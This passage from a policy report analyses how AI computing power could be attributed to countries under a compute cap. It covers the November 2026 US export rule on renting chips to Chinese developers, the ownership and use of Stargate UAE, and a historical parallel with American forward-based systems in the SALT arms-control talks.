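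The requirement for the five countries doesn't apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. This makes it easier for an American cloud company to build in Malaysia than for a Malaysian one. The exception doesn't cover the threshold for restricted customers, so the American company still needs a licence if it rents 800 H100s there to a Chinese developer.

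For the hypothetical campus with 100,000 H100 equivalents, about 130 times the threshold, the two requirements combine as follows:

| Location, owner and tenant | Licence because of the country? | Licence because of the tenant? |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Japanese owner, Chinese tenant | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia, American owner, Chinese tenant | No, but monthly reports | Yes |
| Indonesia, Japanese owner, French tenant | Yes | No, unless the tenant works for a restricted company |
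| Japan, Japanese owner, Chinese tenant | No | Yes |
| Texas, American owner, Chinese tenant | No | No |

The last row follows from the scope of the licence requirement, which applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Chips that an American company buys and installs in Texas have not left the United States, so renting them out falls outside the rule, as National Law Review points out, although BIS described the threshold as covering data centres "wherever located".

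This rule would therefore not stop a Chinese developer that loses its servers in Malaysia from renting replacements in the United States. That might suit Washington, because American authorities have more power over a provider in the United States than over one in Malaysia. But a count that is supposed to follow the customer would then miss that computing power. A cap counted by user would need to include rentals inside the United States, so American cloud companies would have to report their Chinese customers' use to whoever kept the totals.

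### How a seller is supposed to know

The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows, and under US export law knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. A company selling chips to a data centre therefore has to find out about the data centre's customers. BIS expects the company to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including how it checks who owns or controls them, and to keep records.

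If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives data centres a strong reason to cooperate, since an operator that keeps its customer list secret will struggle to buy more chips. It puts less pressure on operators that already have all the chips they want.

BIS has tried to deal with those operators by treating a change of use as a transfer. If a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point, even though nobody has moved or sold a chip. Whoever has the chips must get the licence, even a company that took no part in the original export. According to National Law Review's other article on the rule, a seller that ships chips without a licence must warn the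 buyer about this requirement.

BIS gets its count from these private checks and has not announced its own inspections to verify them. If a Chinese developer rents through a reseller in Singapore, the operator of the Malaysian data centre may know only the reseller, and the chip supplier knows only what the operator has passed on. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators will have to renegotiate contracts to get information about their customers' customers.

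### The dispute over BIS's authority

BIS regulates exports of goods, software and technology, but a cloud customer does not receive the chips. For this reason, BIS previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. The new rule appears to assert broader authority over that service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

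BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law to regulate remote access. Opponents can reasonably ask why BIS needed the bill if it already had the power. Its support for the bill doesn't settle whether it had the power, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they have. The government also seems to have been divided. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies.

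BIS's best defence is that it licenses the chips, not the service. It already restricts exports according to what the recipient will do with the goods, and it calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls". The argument is fairly persuasive for new shipments, because a chip crosses a border and BIS can attach conditions to it. It is harder to accept when the chips have been in the same building for two years and only the customer renting them changes.

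BIS also claimed that some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023. In its view, chips sent to a third country could be "for an entity" in China if a Chinese company was the main user of the data centre. National Law Review describes this as a 50 percent test. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

Both sides can cite the older wording. BIS had mentioned a cloud provider headquartered in China with its data centre elsewhere as an example of an entity covered by the restriction. Such a provider would receive the chips itself, whereas a Chinese tenant of a Malaysian provider receives only computing power. BIS can answer that this was just one example. But companies that relied on its advice about cloud services had little reason to expect the broader reading. It is also awkward for BIS to give existing operators 90 days to obtain a licence that,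 by its own account, some of them should have had from the start.

The two tests can also give opposite results. Suppose that the 50 percent test refers to the share of chips in use:

- A data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company. The tenant is the main user, but its 9.5 million TPP is below the new threshold.
- A data centre has 100,000 H100s and rents 10,000 to a Chinese company. The tenant uses only 10 percent of the site, but its 158 million TPP is 13 times the new threshold.

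A tenant's share of a site is a poor measure of how much computing power it can use, because it can stay below 50 percent by renting at a larger site. Even so, Nvidia seems to have adopted a similar test. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators in November that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. The article gets the rule's starting date wrong, so its account of Nvidia's condition also deserves some caution.

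### The February 2027 deadline and Chinese developers

Data centres that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face future restrictions on chip exports. Applying by that date is not enough. BIS did not expressly define "significant volume" in this provision, although the 12 million TPP threshold is the obvious candidate. VOA reports that BIS repeated the deadline for some existing operators in guidance released on 1 December and said it would decide case by case.

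Nobody outside BIS can yet tell how strict the rule will be in practice. If BIS approves most applications, Chinese companies will keep most of their foreign computing power and BIS will mainly gain information about it. If BIS refuses most applications, the threshold will work much more like a limit on how much computing power each data centre can rent to Chinese companies.

Reports of the rule's effects on Chinese developers rely largely on anonymous sources. According to VOA, Reuters reported on 26 November that GLM-5.5, the next large model from the developer Zhipu, was behind schedule. One source said the rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But Zhipu had planned to release the model in November, and the rule had by then been in force for only a week. Existing rentals were also allowed to continue for the time being. The rule may well prolong the delay, but it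 is unlikely to have caused all of it.

The unnamed person familiar with Moonshot's operations predicted that if the company lost all its foreign computing power, its major releases would come more than a year apart, up from about six months. That is a worst case, since Moonshot could still rent below the threshold and BIS might license some of the rest.

The rule's effect is hard to isolate because American developers have also been trying to stop Chinese companies from training on their models' outputs, a practice known as distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the measures against distillation would probably slow updates to existing models sooner, while limits on rented computing would mostly affect the large initial training runs behind new ones. If he is right, a delayed update this winter would be weak evidence of the rule's effect, and a missing flagship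 model later in 2027 would be stronger evidence.

Much also depends on Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend processors, but Triolo said China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training. He sees 2027 as critical for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. If they can, Chinese developers could move work back to China from Malaysia and Thailand, and BIS would count less rented computing power without a matching fall in the computing power China has.

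## A data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi and the ownership of capacity in partner countries

Stargate UAE is a data-centre complex in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It involves a mix of nationalities similar to that of the invented Indonesian campus in the earlier examples. An Emirati company is building the complex and probably owns the chips. The chips, the planned operators and the main user are American.

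### Who builds, owns and uses Stargate UAE

G42, an Emirati AI company, announced the project in May 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. According to SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 would build the site, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. The site is the first part of a campus planned for five gigawatts.

G42's data-centre business, Khazna, is putting up the buildings and presumably owns them. OpenAI's announcement does not name the owner of the land, but this hardly matters for a count of chips. G42 is clearly an Emirati company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

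Ownership of the chips is less certain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner, but adds that "G42 and/or Oracle" can apparently acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* expects the whole campus to receive up to 500,000 a year. A reader's comment under IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that put G42's direct share at roughly 20 percent, which would be 100,000 chips a year. The other 400,000 would presumably go to American companies. These figures are consistent, but they are second-hand and may describe a plan that has since changed.

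The first phase may have just started running, or it may not have started yet. On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI listed no capacity in operation and projected 200 megawatts, or 253,000 H100 equivalents, for the beginning of December. Its latest satellite image was a year old. More recent evidence comes from people with an interest in the project. Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) reports that the UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that a first batch of chips had reached the country. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) reports that a Khazna executive said in August that two 100-megawatt buildings were enclosed and that customers would get their capacity in 2026. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt, with about 2 million H100 equivalents, in early 2028.

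Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the site's only user. Emiratis will also benefit from the site, mostly through OpenAI's products. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide and said the site could serve an area with up to half the world's population. The state oil company ADNOC agreed in November 2026 to use OpenAI's models to help plan its production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But ADNOC would get access to finished models, so OpenAI would still be the user of the chips under the definition in the first section.

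The rest of the campus could have other tenants. In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft and several chip companies about joining the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

### What the UAE agreed to in return for the chips

The Straits Times reports that the UAE promised to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres. These commitments limit whom the UAE can work with, but they do not settle which country the campus's computing power belongs to. OpenAI describes its partnerships with governments as a way to build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government", a phrase that the US and the UAE could both quote in a dispute over how to count the campus's capacity.

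Chips for the campus need US export licences. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, said on ChinaTalk that the United States extended its controls to the UAE in 2023. The BIS rule of November 2026 has a separate licence requirement for the country. Because US law generally keeps individual export licences confidential, outsiders know little about their conditions, such as whether G42 may rent chips to companies from third countries.

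The November rule's threshold for restricted customers also applies. A data centre can rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without crossing it, which is about 0.3 percent of the first phase.

### The campus under each counting rule

| Counting rule | If G42 owns the chips | If Oracle owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| By location | UAE | UAE |
| By ownership | UAE | United States |
| By user (OpenAI) | United States | United States |
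| Pooled, with the UAE in an American-led group | The group's shared limit | The group's shared limit |

If the UAE stayed outside the American-led group, the campus would count toward the group's limit only where the table shows the United States.

How the campus is counted matters a great deal for a country of the UAE's size. The first phase alone is five times the basic quota of 50,000 H100s that BIS planned for each middle-tier country in 2025. If G42 had obtained approval as a national operator, its allowance for 2027 would have covered the first phase but only about a sixth of the finished site.

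American licensing decisions can also change the result of a count by ownership. According to the Wall Street Journal report, US officials discussed in July 2025 whether to cut off G42's direct access to the chips. If Oracle had bought them instead, the computing power would have moved from the Emirati total to the American one, even though the chips would have been in the same building and done the same work for OpenAI. Under a cap counted by ownership, the US government would therefore have a reason to prefer G42 as the owner, although its security concerns suggest preferring Oracle.

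The campus may also become harder to inspect. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. The Straits Times, citing anonymous sources, reports that UAE officials now plan to spread most of the project over several sites, some of them underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Dispersal within the UAE wouldn't change a count by location, but inspectors would have to visit more sites, and satellite images would reveal less about what had been built.

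### American operators at 775 projects abroad

Stargate UAE is unusually large, but American companies run many other data centres abroad. The best evidence of how many is Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 projects.

In mid-2024 the researchers used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to ask whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed all the data by hand and found existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion.

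The researchers classed a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services, and assigned it the nationality of its headquarters. Amazon and Microsoft counted as American, and Huawei and Alibaba as Chinese. The researchers started from a list of well-known cloud companies, then checked each case to exclude companies that had only supplied money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
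|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects but almost half of the total by value, so their projects were evidently much larger than average. They accounted for 75 percent of the investment with a known operator. Companies from third countries, such as the Japanese owner of the Indonesian campus, account for very little of the value, though some may be among the unknown operators.

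The sample could overstate or understate the American share. Asking about "sovereign" projects probably favored those presented as national infrastructure, so the search could easily have missed an ordinary Amazon site in Ireland. On the other hand, China publishes little about its data centres, and missing Chinese projects would make the American share look too high. The researchers also used investment as a stand-in for computing power, although a dollar buys different amounts in different countries, and the value of many projects was unknown.

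Counting capacity by owner instead of operator can change the figures noticeably. Stargate UAE was announced after the researchers finished collecting data, but they would probably have classed it as American because OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. A count by owner would make it Emirati if G42 owns the chips. At Epoch AI's projected cost of $37.9 billion, adding the site to the data as American would raise the American share of investment from 48 to 53 percent, while adding it as Emirati would lower that share to 43 percent.

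Richardson and colleagues also estimate how much of the world's computing power the US government could claim authority over. They start with the 54 percent located in the United States and add American operators' share of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

Using the 56 percent figure for AI projects gives about 80 percent. Both results are rough because they apply a share of investment, some of it in unbuilt data centres, to existing computing power. They also describe legal reach and would be a poor guide to the American total under a cap, because they include foreign companies' data centres in the United States and leave out capacity that American companies rent from foreign operators.

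### World computing power by country and by owner

Newer estimates cover AI chips specifically. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. Epoch AI's older *AI supercomputers performance share by country* put China at 15 percent in May 2025, but it covered only large clusters.

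The five big American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, while Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned a quarter of the world's total, or about 5 million H100 equivalents. The full American share must be higher, since other American companies own chips too. It probably also exceeds the 72 percent of capacity located in the United States, but the estimates aren't precise enough to show by how much.

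China's share by location is about twice its share by ownership, although most chips that belong to Chinese companies are probably in China. Smuggling may explain part of the gap, because the ownership figures leave out smuggled chips, while customs records can reveal some of them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (plausible range 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's total. Inspectors would have to find these chips before they could count them under any of the rules.

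These estimates don't show who uses the chips. In its ownership data, Epoch AI attributes rented computing power to the cloud company, and Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) warn in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that a machine's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it. A count by user would therefore need worldwide data that nobody has published.

Most American allies have little AI computing capacity of their own. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic. It also found no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. On these figures, counting capacity by location and pooling the United States with its European and Asian allies would add little to the American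 total for now. Adding the UAE could soon make more difference than adding several of those allies.

### Two governments with authority over one site

The UAE can claim authority over Stargate UAE under the territorial principle, which also covers conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects in its territory. The Emirati government could inspect the buildings, demand records from their operators or stop further construction.

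Under the nationality principle, the US government could order Oracle and OpenAI to keep records of training runs in Abu Dhabi or to cut off a particular customer. Richardson and colleagues point out that the United States and China already require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever they store it.

Neither principle guarantees control. If Washington ordered Oracle to shut down a training run and the UAE forbade it to obey, Oracle would break the law of one country or the other. Richardson and colleagues expect that the governments would have to negotiate to settle such conflicts. Nationality also gives Washington little authority over G42. If G42 took over from Oracle as operator, Washington would have to base its authority mainly on OpenAI's role and on the export licences for the chips.

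A treaty could use both principles to check compliance. The UAE would let inspectors count the chips, and the United States would require its companies to report what the chips were used for. Each government could then check part of the other's account.

### National capacity and the American veto

Host governments have a reasonable case against counting such sites as American. They provide the land and electricity, often much of the money, and they want computing power that stays under their own laws. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads cyber security for the UAE government, said that data centres have to be protected as "sovereign assets", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI makes a similar promise to Britain, offering to run its models on local chips "in the UK, for the UK" where jurisdiction matters.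 Neither statement was about a compute cap, but both would support a host that objected to having its national infrastructure added to the US total.

A rival of the United States could reply that Washington has a practical veto over these sites. The UAE needed American approval to get the chips and gave up AI ties with China as part of the deal. It will need more approvals to finish Stargate UAE, because almost nine-tenths of the planned computing power comes after the first phase. American companies would also operate the site. A state can own equipment that another state can prevent it from using, as West Germany did with missiles whose nuclear warheads the United States held.

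Washington's veto is a poor basis for attributing the campus's capacity to the United States. It lets Washington stop the campus from growing, and perhaps interrupt its work, but not train its own models there. Counting all capacity subject to such a veto would also make the American total far too large. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had information about the chips. Under this rule, a French company training its own model in France on Nvidia chips would count against the American quota, because Washington could have refused the licence.

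The rival doesn't need the veto argument for Stargate UAE, because OpenAI's use of the chips is a better reason to count them as American. The host's argument is stronger where local organisations control the computing. Emirati developers have trained their own models, including Jais and K2 Think, which Cabral (2026) mentions in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*. If G42 owned chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi and reserved them for such work, the chips would count as Emirati by location, ownership and user.

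Negotiators could therefore divide the campus's chips according to who has reserved them. The first phase would then add about 203,000 H100 equivalents to the American total and 50,000 to the Emirati one. Contracts would provide most of the evidence, though inspectors would have to check that OpenAI wasn't using chips reserved for G42.

Like Indonesia in the first section's example, the UAE might not want the whole site counted in its total. The finished site would add about 2 million H100 equivalents, roughly what Epoch AI's estimates imply for all of China at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. China would have little reason to agree to an Emirati quota of that size while OpenAI was using most of the chips.

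## American forward-based systems in the SALT negotiations

American and Soviet negotiators argued over a similar problem in the 1970s. The United States kept nuclear-capable aircraft in Western Europe, in East Asia and on carriers, and many of them could reach Soviet territory. American officials called these weapons forward-based systems. Everyone accepted that they belonged to the United States, and neither side proposed counting the bombers in England toward Britain. The two sides disagreed about whether a limit on American weapons should include forward-based systems.

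The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), held between 1969 and 1979, were meant to cap American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. They produced a treaty on missile defences and a five-year freeze on offensive missiles in 1972 (SALT I), then a broader treaty in 1979 (SALT II) that never entered into force. The United States wanted the talks partly because the Soviet arsenal was catching up with its own. In January 1968, the US defence secretary told Congress that the Soviet force of intercontinental missiles had grown from 340 to 720 in a year (Kennedy 1983, *START*).

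### Two definitions of "strategic"

Soviet negotiators called a weapon strategic if it could reach the other side's territory, according to Russian Life (2007). This definition covered an American bomber in England and a shorter-range one on a carrier in the Mediterranean. A Soviet missile aimed at Hamburg did not count, because it couldn't reach the United States.

American negotiators wanted to limit only weapons of intercontinental range. For land-based missiles, the 1979 treaty (reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) defined intercontinental range as more than 5,500 km, the shortest distance between the north-eastern United States and the north-western Soviet Union. The measurement ignored Alaska, which was less than 100 km from Soviet territory.

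| Weapon | Soviet definition | American definition |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles of either side | Counts | Counts |
| American F-111 bombers in England | Counts | Doesn't count |
| American attack aircraft on carriers within reach of Soviet territory | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Soviet SS-4 and SS-5 missiles aimed at Western Europe | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many forward-based aircraft there were. The main types were F-4 and F-111 jets at land bases and A-6 and A-7 attack aircraft on carriers. Most could carry either nuclear or conventional bombs. The U.S. Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history, also lists NATO missiles and the American submarine bases at Holy Loch in Scotland and Rota in Spain. The Soviet Union had roughly 600 SS-4 and SS-5 missiles at the start of the 1970s.

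Even an agreed list would have gone out of date quickly. If a carrier with 30 nuclear-capable aircraft sailed home from the Mediterranean, the American total under the Soviet definition would fall by 30, though the United States would still own the same number of aircraft. Negotiators could have avoided this by counting every aircraft of a suitable type wherever it was, but then the limit would have included aircraft in Florida that were no threat to Moscow.

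The Soviet case rested on geography. A bomb dropped on Kiev does the same damage whether the aircraft took off from England or North Dakota, and the Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States. The Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov argued along these lines in a private conversation with an American, according to a record in the CIA's declassified files. When the American asked whether he was thinking of one-way missions, Vorontsov replied that the aircraft could land in Turkey afterwards. The American countered that Soviet medium-range bombers could attack the United States and land in Cuba, which Vorontsov dismissed as unrealistic.

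The United States based its case on its alliances, since it had stationed the aircraft abroad largely to offset Soviet missiles and bombers aimed at its allies. The Soviet definition would have limited these aircraft while allowing the Soviet Union to expand the forces they offset in Europe. It would also have restricted aircraft that NATO needed for a conventional war. The monograph *Equal Security* describes how NATO's European members organised themselves to influence the American position, because SALT affected their security too.

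The Soviet definition better measured what the two countries could do to each other, but it ignored what the Soviet Union could do to West Germany or Japan. Negotiators could have counted every weapon able to reach the other side or its allies, which would have included the SS-4s and SS-5s as well as the F-111s. In 1972 American officials considered demanding something similar, that Moscow count all equivalent weapons able to reach US forces or bases. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, thought this would mean accepting that SALT should cover "fringe systems".

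### The deadlock of 1969–1971

*The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, a study by a US Air Force colonel (Croker, 1980), reports that in 1968, before the talks began, both governments preferred to leave bombers out. Moscow wanted to avoid limits on its air defences, and Washington accepted that strategic aircraft were hard to distinguish from tactical ones.

At the first session, in Helsinki in late 1969, the Americans proposed freezing both bombers and missiles. The Soviets replied that American forward-based systems in Europe and Asia would have to count. In 1970 the Americans again proposed a freeze on bombers, and the Soviets refused to discuss air defences unless the forward-based aircraft were part of the total.

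In late 1970 the Soviets suggested a separate agreement on missile defences, which would have postponed the argument over offensive weapons. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, objected in a memorandum to President Nixon (Packard, 1970). He argued that the United States would give up its own defensive system without getting any limit on the Soviet missiles that made it necessary.

American officials were no more flexible on the aircraft. The Verification Panel, a committee of senior officials chaired by Kissinger, prepared the American positions. Minutes released by the CIA show that the panel asked for different ways to word a rejection of a Soviet proposal on forward-based systems.

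In May 1971 the American and Soviet governments announced a compromise under which they would negotiate a treaty on missile defences and, alongside it, some limits on offensive weapons. Those limits applied only to missiles, so the negotiators could leave out all bombers, whether they were based in North Dakota or in England.

Croker writes that around this time the United States appeared willing to drop its demand for equal totals if the Soviets dropped the issue of forward-based systems. This comes close to a direct trade, but he does not cite a signed bargain. In July, officials from several agencies in Washington pressed to revisit part of the American position. Kissinger feared that this would reopen the question of forward-based systems, which he considered settled.

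### The unequal ceilings of 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. It froze missile numbers for five years and did not mention forward-based systems. It limited each side to the land-based missiles it had already built or was building. Both sides could add missiles on submarines if they scrapped the same number of older missiles (Atomic Archive, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*). A protocol set the submarine ceilings (reproduced in Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*).

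| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without scrapping older ones | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed in total | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The Department of Defense's history gives 744 for the American submarine launchers, but the protocol's figure is 710.

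It would be wrong to add the 710 to the 1,054, because the last 54 submarine launchers had to replace older missiles. The totals under the freeze were:

United States: 1,054 + 656 = 1,710
Soviet Union: 1,618 + 740 = 2,358

The agreement allowed the Soviet Union 648 more launchers than the United States. Many people have called this compensation for American advantages in other areas, but they disagree about which ones. Croker lists forward-based systems, heavy bombers and the American lead in missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target. The U.S. Department of Defense mentions warheads, multiple-warhead technology and accuracy, but not forward-based systems. It records separately that Moscow agreed to an American request to keep those systems out of the agreement.

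Much of the difference has a simpler explanation. The agreement froze both countries roughly where they were, after the Soviets had been building faster, and it left out heavy bombers, of which the United States had far more. Later in 1972 the Verification Panel put the totals, including heavy bombers, at about 2,200 for the United States and 2,500 for the Soviet Union. That gap is only about 300, so leaving out bombers accounts for more than half of the difference of 648. Forward-based systems may have been part of the reason Washington tolerated the rest, but no document gives a figure for them.

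Some evidence also suggests that the question was still open. An American briefing paper, *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), predicted that critics would call forward-based systems and allied forces the only bargaining assets left for the next round. That criticism would have made little sense if Moscow had accepted the higher missile ceilings as compensation for the aircraft. American officials also expected the Soviets to raise the issue again.

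Whatever the reason for the unequal ceilings, Congress did not want them repeated. In an amendment sponsored by Senator Henry Jackson, it asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower levels of strategic forces than the Soviet Union. After that, an administration would have found it very hard to accept a lower total in exchange for leaving American aircraft in Europe uncounted.

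### From the second round to Vladivostok

Before the second round opened in November 1972, the Verification Panel considered several responses to a new Soviet demand. The United States could refuse to discuss forward-based systems until the two sides had agreed on intercontinental weapons, offer token measures, or promise not to build up forward-based systems enough to undermine the treaty. Nixon's instructions were to delay. Kissinger considered the issue critical to relations with NATO and to the freedom to move American forces in the future.

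The Pentagon wanted equal totals above all. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs argued in May 1973 that equality at 2,500 launchers would be better than an agreement that gave the Soviets more. Philip Odeen, one of Kissinger's aides, thought the United States might have to offer something in return for equal totals, perhaps discussions of forward-based systems.

Moscow softened its position first. When it made a new proposal in October 1973, Kissinger's staff concluded that it no longer required a deal on forward-based systems before making progress on everything else.

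A year later, in Moscow, Brezhnev offered Kissinger ceilings of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. He justified the difference of 200 as compensation for British and French submarine missiles. Kissinger saw little military harm in this, since the planned American force was well below either ceiling:

1,000 land-based missiles + 496 Poseidon + 240 Trident + 240 B-1 bombers = 1,976

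Kissinger told President Ford that a Soviet advantage of 200 would bring no meaningful strategic benefit, but that accepting it might hurt him politically. He suggested equal ceilings of 2,400 from 1984. Until then the United States would stay at 2,200, and in return the Soviets would have no more than 1,120 missiles with multiple warheads.

Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974 and agreed that each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including up to 1,320 missiles with multiple warheads. The total excluded forward-based systems, and neither side got a higher ceiling because of them.

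Both leaders gave up positions their governments had held for years. Brezhnev dropped the demand to count forward-based systems, which a US government study held by the Reagan Library calls a significant concession. He also gave up the extra 200 launchers. The Soviet Union already had about 2,500 and would have had to retire some. Ford accepted equality in missiles with multiple warheads, although Nixon had proposed that June to allow 1,100 for the United States and 700 for the Soviet Union. The agreement also didn't limit throw weight, the payload a missile can lift. Soviet missiles had a large advantage in throw weight, which Defence Secretary James Schlesinger had wanted to reduce.

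These changes are documented, but it is less certain that they were traded for one another. Some American defenders of SALT II later described Vladivostok as an exchange that let Moscow keep its heavy missiles and Washington keep its forward-based aircraft. The Department of Defense's account records both results but does not describe them as a trade. Each government probably judged the package as a whole and did not value the aircraft separately.

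American officials knew that the aircraft mattered. At a National Security Council meeting on 2 December, Kissinger counted their exclusion among the successes of the summit. He observed that the aircraft could badly hurt the Soviet Union if the United States struck first, which was the Soviet case for counting them. Schlesinger interrupted him, saying, "I hope you will not use that argument publicly."

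### Cruise missiles and the non-circumvention clause

The Vladivostok agreement left other weapons unsettled. By early 1975 the two delegations disagreed fundamentally over cruise missiles and a new Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021).

Cruise missiles, small unmanned aircraft that fly to their target at low altitude, had come up only indirectly at Vladivostok. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Ford confirming that he wanted any ballistic missile with a range over 700 km to count as one launcher. The accord lowered the range to 600 km for missiles carried by heavy bombers. But the Americans held that this applied only to ballistic missiles, which follow a high arc, and that cruise missiles were exempt up to a range of 3,000 km. In August 1975 the Soviet ambassador complained to Kissinger that the United States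 would get "11,000 free warheads".

Cruise missiles also threatened to bring back the argument over forward-based systems. A cruise missile with a range of 2,500 km was not intercontinental, but it could reach Moscow from a truck in West Germany. Any limit would also be hard to verify because, as Huisken points out, inspectors cannot reliably tell a cruise missile's range or type of warhead from its appearance, its test flights or the vehicle that carries it.

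The negotiators dealt with this by making part of the agreement temporary. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty would last through 1985, while a protocol of about three years covered cruise missiles and some other disputed weapons. The protocol, which CVCE reproduces, barred both sides from deploying land- or sea-based cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 km.

The protocol gave Moscow a limit on some new forward-based weapons for the first time. But it was due to expire at the end of 1981, and NATO planned to deploy American ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe from 1983. The protocol also allowed flight tests of missiles with a single warhead, so Washington could have complied with it without delaying the deployment.

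The non-circumvention clause, Article XII, had no expiry date of its own within the treaty's life. In it, each side promised not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The Ford Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), a draft from November of that year, had separate articles on circumvention and on transferring weapons to other countries, but the final treaty kept only the article on circumvention. The American government told its allies that the clause would not affect existing cooperation and that it would consider transfers of weapons or technology case by case.

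Article XII might also have applied to forward-based systems. In 1972, American officials considered promising not to undermine the treaty with a build-up in Europe. In 1974, they discussed a similar idea, which was to prevent either side from getting around the limits by building up weapons that the treaty did not cover. Article XII was broad enough for Moscow to complain about such a build-up, but it contained no number by which to judge one.

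In 1977 the US Air Force replaced F-4s at Lakenheath, in England, with F-111s that could fly much deeper into Soviet territory. The American total under the Vladivostok formula did not change. If the United States had made a similar replacement under SALT II, the Soviet Union could have called it circumvention, and the United States could have answered that both governments had deliberately left the aircraft out. The treaty's non-circumvention clause would not have settled the dispute.

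### The Backfire bomber and the Soviet assurances

Some Americans made the reverse argument about the Tu-22M, or Backfire. This Soviet aircraft was suited to attacks on Europe and on ships, but they wanted it counted as a strategic bomber because it might reach the United States.

Croker gives its combat radius without refuelling as more than 2,500 nautical miles, or about 4,600 km. That is too short for a return flight from the north-western Soviet Union to the north-eastern United States, which are at least 5,500 km apart. It could probably make the trip if it refuelled in the air or flew one way. The aircraft had a refuelling probe, but *The New York Times* reported at the time that the Soviet Union had no tanker fleet to supply it.

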